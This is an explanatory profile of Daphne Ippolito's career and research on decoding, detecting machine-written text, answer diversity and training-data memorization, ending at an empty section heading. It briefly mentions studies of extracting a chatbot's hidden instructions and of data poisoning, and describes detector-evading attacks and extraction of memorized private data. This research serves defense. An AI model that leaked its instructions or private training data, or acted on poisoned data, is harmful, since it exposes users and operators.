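# Daphne Ippolito: career and research at Penn, Google and Carnegie Mellon

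## Who is Daphne Ippolito, and what path led from Penn to Google and Carnegie Mellon?

Daphne Ippolito is a computer scientist who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots and other systems that write text. She is an assistant professor in the Language Technologies Institute, part of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Her first-person biography on the website of Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that funds her research, lists both posts. She is also an affiliate of CMU's Machine Learning Department and of CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute.

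Ippolito had ties to both a university and Google before she became a professor. During her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), she had one supervisor at the university and another at Google, and by the last year she was working part-time for the company.

### What a language model is

Ippolito (2021), in *Understanding the Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Text Generation*, her doctoral dissertation, defines a language model as any model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. A good one gives a natural-sounding sentence a high probability and gibberish a low one. Most models work from left to right, on the assumption that the probability of a word depends only on the words before it. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

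P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The same factors are enough to generate text. A program computes the probabilities for the next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The rule for picking the word is called the decoding strategy, and some of Ippolito's first work on language was about it.

Older models, called n-gram models, got their probabilities by counting. A 3-gram model uses only the two preceding words and counts how often each possible third word followed them in a collection of text. It gives zero probability to any combination missing from the collection, unless its builders correct for this, and the storage an n-gram model needs grows exponentially with n. In practice n stayed between 1 and 5, which provides too little context to keep a paragraph coherent.

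Neural language models replace the counts with a learned function. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and from the embeddings of the earlier words it computes a predicted embedding for the next position. It multiplies this prediction with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary to get a score for each, and a final step (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network so that the word which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of n words, the quantity to make small is

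loss = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

A network can lower this number by learning how English works or by memorizing the text, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Much of Ippolito's later research is about memorization.

Current models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words, so they can build a rare word from familiar pieces. Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

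### Penn

Ippolito worked on computer vision before language. The earliest entry on her page in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, *Daphne Ippolito*, is a 2016 preprint on image motion with Andrew Jaegle, Stephen Phillips and Kostas Daniilidis. It is about how a program can learn the way a scene moves from unlabelled image sequences. The same four published a later paper on the problem at a machine learning conference in 2018. That year Ippolito also co-wrote a paper that combined images and language, on learning translations from a large multilingual collection of images. The idea behind such work is that if two words in different languages go with similar pictures, they probably mean the same thing. Her co-authors included Chris Callison-Burch, a professor of computer and information science at Penn, who became her supervisor.

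In her dissertation's acknowledgements, Ippolito credits two other people with her move into language research. She thanks Lyle Ungar, a Penn professor, for "convincing me to try my hand at NLP research" (natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language). She writes that João Sedoc's class on dialog systems started her on the path to the dissertation. Both soon became her co-authors on ChatEval, a 2019 tool for evaluating chatbots. The dissertation draws on eight publications, the earliest of which is another 2019 paper, a comparison of decoding strategies whose co-authors include Sedoc and Callison-Burch.

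The second supervisor was Douglas Eck, then a senior research director at Google Research. The committee had three members from Penn (Ungar, Dan Roth and Marianna Apidianaki) and one from Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups. The Google Brain member was David Grangier, who had written with Ippolito on story generation. She thanks Callison-Burch and Eck for encouraging her to pursue "an unconventional PhD". All eight publications were joint work with people at Penn, Google or both, so Ippolito closes the sections of the main chapters with a summary of her own contributions. She argues in the thesis that researchers need to understand machine-written text much better before anyone can safely deploy the systems widely.

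The dissertation's title page gives the year as 2021, but the Schmidt Sciences biography and an older Google Research staff page, *Daphne Ippolito*, put the doctorate in 2022. The later year is the better one for the degree. The dissertation lists several publications from 2022, including a February preprint, so Ippolito must have kept revising the text after 2021.

While at Penn, Ippolito also co-wrote papers outside her language research, on contact-tracing apps for COVID-19. Governments and researchers were designing these apps in early 2020 to record which phones had been close to each other, so that the owners could learn of a possible infection. In March 2020 she wrote a preprint with Hyunghoon Cho and Yun William Yu on the apps' privacy considerations and trade-offs. She was then one of many authors, including the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, of a white paper on an app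 named COVI. dblp also lists a short 2021 article in a medical informatics journal on the "inherent privacy limitations" of decentralized apps, in which the phones do the matching themselves and no central server holds the contacts.

Even a decentralized app can reveal private information, because someone who gets a warning and met only one person on the day in question can work out who was ill. A year later, Ippolito took up a similar problem in language models, where a company may keep its training data private but the finished model may still reveal parts of it. Her interest in privacy came before the best-known papers on memorization (a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data), though this isn't enough to say that one line of work led to the other.

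### Google

Ippolito collaborated with Google before working there. Eck co-authored a November 2019 preprint on how people and programs detect machine-written text. MIT's 2021 profile for Rising Stars, a programme for early-career researchers, describes Ippolito as a final-year doctoral student who had recently started part-time as a research scientist at Google Brain. A speaker profile on Underline, a site for conference talks, lists the same two roles. After the doctorate, Ippolito became a senior research scientist. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, so older and newer biographies give different names for the employer.

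At Google, Ippolito worked on PaLM and Gemma, two of the company's families of language models. Her individual contribution is hard to determine, because the PaLM paper has 67 authors and she writes only of "several large team projects".

Smaller projects better show what the link between the two institutions made possible. In 2022 Callison-Burch, Ippolito and four others proposed the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons as a test for dialog systems. According to the summary on the Google Research page, they assembled nearly 900 games with 7,000 players, 800,000 turns of dialogue, 500,000 dice rolls and about 58 million words. They trained a large language model to produce the next turn, either as one of the characters or as the Dungeon Master, the player who runs the game. The model had to produce dialogue both inside the fiction and outside it, such as when players argue about rules. Human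 raters judged whether its turns were plausible and interesting, and the team separately tested how well it could track the state of the game.

### Carnegie Mellon

According to the Google page, which dates from before the move, Ippolito was to start as an assistant professor at CMU in fall 2023. In *Chris Callison-Burch*, a career summary written for a promotion, Callison-Burch later listed her first among his former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who hold faculty posts, and gave her employer as CMU's Language Technologies Institute.

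Ippolito's teaching is closely related to her research. In spring 2026 she and Fernando Diaz taught LLM Applications, a graduate course on large language models. *Teaching*, a web page by one of the course assistants, lists the course's main topics as applications, prompting (how to word a request to a model), fine-tuning (training an already trained model further for a particular purpose) and alignment (trying to make models behave as people intend).

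Since 2023 Ippolito has published with new co-authors. dblp lists four works with Yiming Zhang as first author and Ippolito as last, the usual order in computer science for a student and an adviser. They cover whether outsiders can extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, how to make a model's answers more varied, a chess program that plays more like a person, and data poisoning, which is planting text in a training set to change how the model behaves. Ippolito also has two 2024 papers with Harshita Diddee, one on whether methods for selecting instruction data hold up beyond the setting where they were first tried, and one on adapting a model to a particular style of writing.

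The Schmidt Sciences biography lists Ippolito under the Science of Trustworthy AI, a grant programme for basic research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI systems. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists many project titles without investigators or sums. Several would suit her, including one on privacy risks in multi-agent systems and one on interventions in pretraining, but matching her to any of them would be guesswork. The programme seems to have grown out of a smaller one, which the funder announced in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) with 27 projects. Granted AI, a grant search service, reproduces a list of grantees that includes her frequent co-author Florian Tramèr but not Ippolito, so her award may well be later. The same service reports that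 the 2026 call offered up to $1 million in its lower tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in its upper tier.

Ippolito has also helped organise academic events, including a workshop on creativity at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and one on very large language models at ICLR in 2021. She was a chair of the student research workshop at NAACL 2022, a major conference on language processing, and co-edited the proceedings of the 2024 International Natural Language Generation Conference in Tokyo.

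### The main collaborators

Seven people come up so often that the rest of Ippolito's career is hard to follow without knowing who they are. The counts below come from the dblp record up to March 2025 and treat a preprint and its published version as one work.

| Collaborator | Joint works | First joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Callison-Burch | 16 | 2018, translation through images |
| Nicholas Carlini | 14 | 2021, removing duplicates from training data |
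| Katherine Lee | 13 | 2021, removing duplicates from training data |
| Florian Tramèr | 10 | 2021, memorization |
| Matthew Jagielski | 8 | 2021, memorization |
| Chiyuan Zhang | 6 | 2021, removing duplicates from training data |
| Douglas Eck | 4 | 2019, detecting machine-written text |

The counts of shared works overlap a great deal. For instance, Carlini is an author of all ten works Ippolito wrote with Tramèr, and one 2022 paper on memorization has six authors: Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski, Lee, Tramèr and Zhang. In the dissertation, Ippolito thanks Carlini, Lee, Jagielski and Zhang among her collaborators and mentors at Google. Tramèr is at ETH Zurich, according to Granted AI.

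Ippolito's collaborators fall roughly into two groups. The earlier group formed around her two supervisors and worked mostly on the quality and detection of generated text. A later group, around Carlini and Lee, works on privacy and security. People from both groups worked on the 2021 paper about duplicates in training data, which Callison-Burch and Eck wrote with Carlini, Lee, Zhang and Ippolito.

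Ippolito's biographies changed in the same way. The 2021 MIT profile covered the properties of language models and the text they generate, along with possible uses in creative fields. On the Google page, Ippolito wrote about the models' limitations, particularly memorization, and about tools for creative writing. The newer biography for Schmidt Sciences doesn't mention creative writing by name. It lists privacy and security issues in systems built on large language models first, followed by the relationship between training data and what a model can do, and ways of making language models more usable for diverse tasks.

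## What has Ippolito found about the quality, variety and detectability of machine-written text?

In her dissertation, Ippolito argues for caution because models sometimes copy their training data and because they choose words differently from people. She argues that anyone who builds a text generator has to trade quality (text that readers find fluent and sensible) against diversity (varied and uncommon words), and that this choice affects how easily people and programs can recognise the text as machine-written.

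She had measured this trade-off in the 2019 comparison of decoding strategies, with Reno Kriz and three others. They generated ten replies to each line of a conversation with each strategy, and human raters judged the replies for fluency, adequacy and interest. The strategies with the most varied replies got the worst ratings. The correlation between variety and ratings was −0.41 when variety was measured by the share of distinct word pairs, and −0.77 for two other measures. After the line "Look, nobody knows we did it," purely random choice produced "We didn't have a plan I engineered a policy." Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply as a whole, produced "I don't know what to say", and many of its other replies began with "I don't know". Ippolito notes that the link between higher probability and higher quality breaks down for text with extremely high probability.

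### How decoding strategies work

Suppose a model is continuing the words *The dog ate my* and has only five candidates for the next word. Ippolito's dissertation uses this opening, with *homework* as the likely word and *brains* as the unlikely one. The other words and all the numbers below are invented.

| Next word | Untruncated sampling | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| homework | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
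| dinner | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| shoe | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
| sofa | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| brains | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Untruncated sampling picks a word at random according to the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Here the two words kept have probabilities that add up to 0.81, so the program divides each probability by 0.81 to make the total one again. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most probable words up to a total probability of p. Here the first three add up to 0.90, so the program divides each probability by 0.90. Top-k always keeps the same number of words, while nucleus sampling keeps few when they hold most of the probability and hundreds when it is spread widely.

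Another setting, temperature, can change the probabilities without removing any words. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the first column unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 raises *homework* to 0.77 and lowers *brains* to less than 0.01.

The two least likely words have a combined probability of 0.10. If all 20 steps of a sentence were like this one, untruncated sampling would put at least one such word into 88% of sentences (1 − 0.9²⁰). Some unlikely words are reasonable, but one *brains* is enough to make a reader suspicious. Both kinds of truncation exclude *brains*, but they also exclude *sofa*, which a human writer would sometimes use, and make *homework* more common than it should be. Nobody would notice this in a single sentence, but a program can detect it by counting words over a whole passage.

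### Readers against classifiers

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that was then among the best available. They generated 250,000 texts with each of the three decoding strategies and paired these with 250,000 excerpts of web text of the kind in GPT-2's training data. They trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The main one was a version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text. A much simpler one used only counts of each token.

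People did the same task. They saw the first 16 tokens of an excerpt and guessed whether a person or a program had written it, then guessed again as they saw longer pieces, up to 192 tokens. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did no better than chance. The team then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them as a group. The paper calls these students "expert raters", though they had little training. The table gives the share of correct answers on the longest excerpts, where random guessing would give 50%.

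| Decoding strategy | BERT classifier | Token counts only | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. With top-k, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of the probability, while in human text and the other two strategies it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. The results for human readers come from only 74 to 87 judgements of machine text per strategy, so the gap between 71% and 77% means little, and Ippolito and her co-authors treat those two strategies as equally hard for readers.

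Across all strategies, the expert raters were right about 71.4% of the longest excerpts. The abstract gives a slightly higher failure rate, over 30%, for multi-sentence excerpts. The best raters reached 85% accuracy or more, but two raters picked at random agreed on only 59% of excerpts. Raters tended to notice errors of meaning, such as a passage that made Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital", while the classifiers relied more on statistical oddities.

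The classifiers were each trained on text from the same model and decoding strategy as the test text, an advantage they wouldn't have outside the laboratory. When Ippolito and colleagues gave untruncated text to a classifier trained on top-k text, its accuracy fell from 90% to 44%, below chance. A classifier trained on nucleus text was 78% to 81% accurate on all three kinds of text.

### Real or Fake Text

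The detection study tested whole excerpts, but people who use a language model usually write the beginning themselves. Ippolito thought of a game about this in spring 2020, while she and Callison-Burch were teaching a course on text generation. According to Penn Engineering, she suggested it to two students, Liam Dugan and Arun Kirubarajan, as their final project. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) introduced the resulting website, Real or Fake Text.

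A player sees a passage of ten sentences, one at a time. The first is always human-written, and at some point a language model may take over for the rest. The player has to stop at the first machine-written sentence. Stopping there earns five points, each sentence of delay loses one point, and stopping too early earns nothing.

For the main study in *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), students in two sections of a Penn course on artificial intelligence played 42,165 rounds. The team kept 21,646 after removing suspicious play and balancing the data. Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. In rounds with some machine text, they stopped at a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time, but they were less skilled than this suggests, because Ippolito reports in the dissertation that they also stopped in 61.3% of the rounds written entirely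 by people. As a check, the team included rounds in which one news article changed into another. Players averaged 2.75 points out of five on these, against 2.08 over the whole study, so they often missed even an obvious break.

The evidence that people can learn the task comes from comparing the two sections. Students in one got fixed course credit and basic instructions. In the other, students got a detailed guide to the mistakes that models make, and their credit depended on their scores. Scores in the second group rose with practice (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and points), while those in the first didn't (−0.06). The main message of Penn Engineering's announcement, *Real or Fake Text?*, is that people can learn to spot the difference.

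That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The groups differed in both reward and instruction, so it's impossible to tell which helped. The correlations cover only players with at least 100 rounds, and the first group had just 13 of those, against 81 in the second. The scoring is also a problem, because late guesses can earn points but early ones can't. Ippolito writes that many students discovered they could earn more for their time by always picking a late sentence. The team removed runs of identical guesses, but players who gradually chose later sentences would still seem to have improved.

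Players who picked a sentence because it defied common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted the sentence before it averaged more than 2.5 points. Those who blamed the grammar averaged 1.78, the lowest of any reason. Recipes were easier than news or stories, probably because each began with a list of ingredients, so players could notice when a step used something unlisted, such as cream.

Players also scored higher against a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than against one with 1.5 billion. A later round with the much larger GPT-3 showed no significant further change. Dugan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the game, which shows one sentence at a time and which they think would need far more data to tell the best models apart.

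### Cues and detectors

In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Ippolito explained how to recognise machine-written text in MIT Technology Review's *How to spot AI-generated text*. She said an easy cue in a long enough text is that "the word 'the' occurs too many times". Typos are a good sign of a human author, she added, because language models rarely make them. Readers can also look for implausible statements, such as that a cup of coffee takes 60 minutes to make, and they get better at spotting machine-written text with practice. She wished for a browser plug-in that would mark such text on a page.

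These cues are a poor guide to current models unless someone tests them again. The one about "the" comes from the GPT-2 experiments, and even there token counts were a much weaker signal under nucleus sampling than under top-k. Post-training has since changed which words models prefer. Typos are easy to fake because a user can ask the model for them. The advice about implausible statements had the best support, which came from the game, but it works only while models make such mistakes. The larger GPT-2 was already harder to catch than the small one.

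Automatic detectors had the same trouble with new conditions. By 2024 many developers were advertising accuracies of 99% or more. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), whose eight-author team included Ippolito and Callison-Burch, built a common test called *RAID* from over 6 million generated texts. It covers 11 models, 8 kinds of writing, 4 decoding strategies and 11 adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a text that hide its origin. They ran 12 detectors on it, including four commercial-style systems whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The detectors failed easily under attack, on models they hadn't met before, and when the sampling strategy changed or a repetition penalty was added, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words. Ippolito and her co-authors had found the same weakness in their own classifiers in 2019. An advertised accuracy is therefore of little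 use to buyers unless it was measured on texts like the ones they want to check.

### Wordcraft

Ippolito also argues in her dissertation that researchers should judge text generators as parts of tools for real work, as well as on isolated tasks. Her case study is creative writing. An invented fact is an error in a translation, but it may give a story writer an idea. Some authors already use decks of cards with random prompts to get ideas.

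Wordcraft, which Ippolito built with Ann Yuan, Andy Coenen, Emily Reif and others, is a text editor with a built-in language model. Writers can ask it to continue a story, fill a gap in the middle, or rewrite a passage in any style or to follow any instruction, such as ending on a cliffhanger. They can also ask open questions, such as what should happen next. A well-worded prompt was enough for rewriting, but filling gaps worked best with a model given extra training for that task.

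Amateur and professional writers both tried Wordcraft, and Ippolito, who helped build it, concludes that it was a valuable assistant for creative writing. Writers using an assistant can discard many bad suggestions and keep one good one, so this conclusion is little evidence of how well the model writes alone.

At Carnegie Mellon, Ippolito returned to the problem of controlling generated text. In 2025 she, Vinay Samuel, Harshita Diddee and Yiming Zhang published CIE, a method that sets the length of a model's response with a signal on a continuous scale. It controlled length more reliably than a written request did.

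### Variety in newer models

In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models give different ideas when a writer asks for several. Ippolito supervised the project, suggested comparing the models with people and proposed alternative ways of prompting them. The benchmark has 1,100 requests, each of which has many good answers. The team wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

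The first measure is the number of different answers among ten. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names isn't a new story. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on them to do the rest. The second measure, utility, adds quality:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × (n₁u₁ + p·n₂u₂ + … + pᵏ⁻¹·nₖuₖ)

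Here k is the number of answers and uᵢ is the quality of answer i, scored from 1 to 10 by another model. The factor nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The number p, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would get a utility of 2.24.

They tested 20 models. A selection follows, in which B stands for billions of parameters.

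| Model | Utility | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.36 | 1.76 |

In Google's Gemma family, the larger models did worse on both measures. The pattern was less consistent in other families. Meta's largest Llama beat the 70B version, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than its smaller version. Variety alone can also mislead. The smallest Llama gave the largest number of different answers of all 20 models, but its low utility suggests that many of them were bad. The classifier used to count different answers is also far from perfect, with its agreement with human labels given as 79% in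 the main text and 71% in an appendix.

For comparison, eight of the authors answered the 100 handwritten requests. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while five sample answers from GPT-4o all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight colleagues at one university are a small and rather uniform group, so a broader sample would probably have given even more varied answers.

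The models produced these results at a temperature of 1 and without truncation. In Ippolito's work with GPT-2, much of the sameness came from the decoding strategy, and an operator could undo it by sampling from more words. The newer models already concentrate probability on a few words before any truncation. Zhang and colleagues think training is responsible, because post-training often rewards a single good response to each request.

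Users can get some variety back by asking for it repeatedly. The team tested three models and found that rewording requests or adding a standing instruction to give unusual answers did little. When they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the human group's variety. They add that variety isn't always welcome, since a person who asks twice about a medical problem may well want the same answer.

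Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) soon made a broader claim in *Artificial Hivemind*, where they argued that models repeat one another as well as themselves. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings on a similarity scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of cases, the answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or, less often, a weaver.

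Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score means little without a proper comparison. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 because they shared a topic and format. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The original study also had no human comparison, whereas NoveltyBench has a small one. The critics also object to the description of two groups of metaphors. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% and the weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. This corrects the description, but the models still don't look very original.

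The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues want changes in training, as Ippolito's group had, so that variety doesn't depend on the user. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises the measured variety, and point out that it is inexpensive and open to anyone. That is probably enough for a writer who knows to ask again, but it doesn't help the many people who each ask once and get much the same answer.

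## What did the work with Carlini, Tramèr and others show about models copying their training data?

Language models sometimes repeat their training data. From 2021, Ippolito worked with Nicholas Carlini, Katherine Lee, Florian Tramèr and others to study how often this happens.

Copying matters for privacy because text gathered from the web contains names, phone numbers and addresses. Even a detail that was already public can do harm when it turns up somewhere unexpected. Copying also raises copyright concerns, since a user may publish a passage without knowing that somebody else wrote it. It distorts evaluation too. Researchers test a model on text they held back from training, but if the training set contains copies of that text, a model that has memorized them looks better than it is.

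### An exact definition

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave a definition of memorization that later studies have often used. A passage of training text is "extractable with k tokens of context" if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling.

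They give the example of a training set that contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues the first four words with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In the experiments, the continuation was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. For a training passage of 200 tokens, the researchers gave the model the first 150 and counted the passage as extractable only if the model's next 50 tokens all matched the original.

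### Removing duplicates

In the earliest of these studies, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues examined four standard datasets and found duplicates in all of them. In C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. The makers of C4 had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs, but many pages that differed only in a place name or a date remained.

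The team built two tools. One finds every run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and removes the extra copies. It lists every stretch of text that runs from some position to the end of the dataset and sorts the list alphabetically, which puts identical passages next to each other. The other tool, which Ippolito ran, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into short overlapping sequences and estimates, for a pair of documents,

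similarity = (sequences in both documents) / (sequences in either document)

The tool then compares the likely pairs more closely to confirm them. It flagged 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

The researchers then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that belonged to a run of 50 or more tokens copied exactly from the training data.

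| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token runs removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Lee and colleagues describe this as ten times less copying, and the reductions in the table range from about sixfold to fourteenfold. The models trained on the deduplicated data were no worse at predicting text that had no duplicates in the training set.

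The study also showed how duplicates make a model look better in tests than it is. In RealNews, 14.4% of the documents held back for testing had a near copy in the training set. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on another of the datasets, had a perplexity of 10.11 on test examples with near copies in its training data and 23.58 on the rest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Including the examples with near copies improved the model's overall score slightly, to 21.77.

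Credits and attributions often recur across many pages, so deduplication may remove a passage's attribution and leave the passage. The team did not measure this effect. They also counted all copying alike, whether of a phone number, a common phrase or a famous quotation. Deduplication was spreading anyway. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an open language model, the developers of every larger model except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either had used some form of deduplication or had published too little about their data for anyone to tell.

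### Model size, repetition and prompt length

An earlier attack on GPT-2 had identified only about 600 memorized passages, which gave little indication of the total. Carlini and colleagues could measure memorization more directly because they had the training data. They tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte dataset used to train them. Heavily repeated passages are rare in a random sample, so the team built a sample that included many of them.

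Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict text better in general, which could explain the increase, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, and most of that difference must come from memorization.

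The share also rose steadily with the number of copies in the training set, although the models reproduced some passages that had only a few copies. It rose with prompt length too. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. Someone who needs 450 tokens of a document to get the next 50 already has most of it, so the higher figure is a poor measure of what a stranger could learn. It is more useful to an auditor, because testing only short prompts would miss much of what a model has memorized.

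The sample contained so much repeated text that these percentages don't describe typical training text. With random passages of 1,000 tokens, the largest model completed the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the smallest and 2% for GPT-2. From this the team estimated that at least 1% of the Pile could be extracted from the largest model.

The results only partly held for other families of models. In Google's T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a text, copying also grew with size but was about ten times rarer. It didn't rise smoothly with repetition, partly because some of the repeated passages were mostly blank space. Models trained on deduplicated C4 copied less, but the benefit disappeared for passages with more than about 100 copies in the original data, probably because some near copies had survived the cleaning. Size was a much poorer predictor of copying between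 families than within one. A 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family had memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Meta had both deduplicated the training data and changed the mix of sources, and Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell how much each mattered.

### Rare text and common text

A model may complete a software licence because thousands of pages carry it. An exact-match test counts this in the same way as a sentence from a single private letter. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure that separates the two:

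mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x not in S′]

x is a training document, S and S′ are random subsets of the training set, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is the model's performance on x, measured in this study as the share of x's tokens that it predicted correctly. E is an average over many subsets and training runs. The formula gives the expected performance on x of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without x.

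To estimate the two averages, the team trained 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models saw any given document and 300 did not. An old announcement in capital letters by the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models trained without it. A formulaic article about stock options scored only 0.04, because the models trained without it had learned from near-identical articles about other companies. Among documents with near duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), whereas exact-match tests find more memorization in repeated text.

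The measure can miss privacy risks. If a phone number appears on fifty pages, removing one of them from the training data changes little, so that page gets a low score even though a model may well reproduce the number. The measure also requires training hundreds of models, which is impractical for large systems. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the formula and proposes a way to tell memorization from generalization that takes less computation.

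*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) shows why a comparison is needed. OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, while a reference model with less exposure to the functions did so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that OLMo 3 reproduced and the reference model didn't. By this comparison, about two thirds of what looked like copying was code that a model could produce without the extra exposure.

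### Near copies

Exact matching can also miss real copying. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) by building a filter against exact copies and examining what still got through. The filter, which was Ippolito's idea, works as the model writes. If the next token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data, the program rejects that token and chooses another. The list is in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't on the list.

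The filter blocked exact copies, but the models still produced text very close to the original. They made a spelling error, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the same passage. A reader would call the result a copy, but an exact-match test would not detect it. Near copies also got past the filter in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model never repeats a training passage word for word, even if the model still revealed what the passage contained.

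When the team repeated the earlier GPT-Neo measurements and also counted near copies, the share of memorized passages rose to at most about twice the earlier figure. They warn that their cut-off for a near copy, 0.75 on a standard measure of overlap, probably includes some false cases and misses some real ones.

The paper's list of contributions credits Ippolito with the experiments on GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Both models often produced near copies of licences, speeches, the openings of novels and song lyrics. The PaLM model with 540 billion parameters did this much more often than the one with 62 billion.

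Exact matching is quick and catches indisputable copying, and Ippolito and colleagues didn't propose giving it up. It remains common. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses it with prompts and continuations of 16, 32 and 50 tokens. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens but questions whether so strict a rule is a robust definition of memorization, after finding a lot of boilerplate in its code samples.

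### Image generators and ChatGPT

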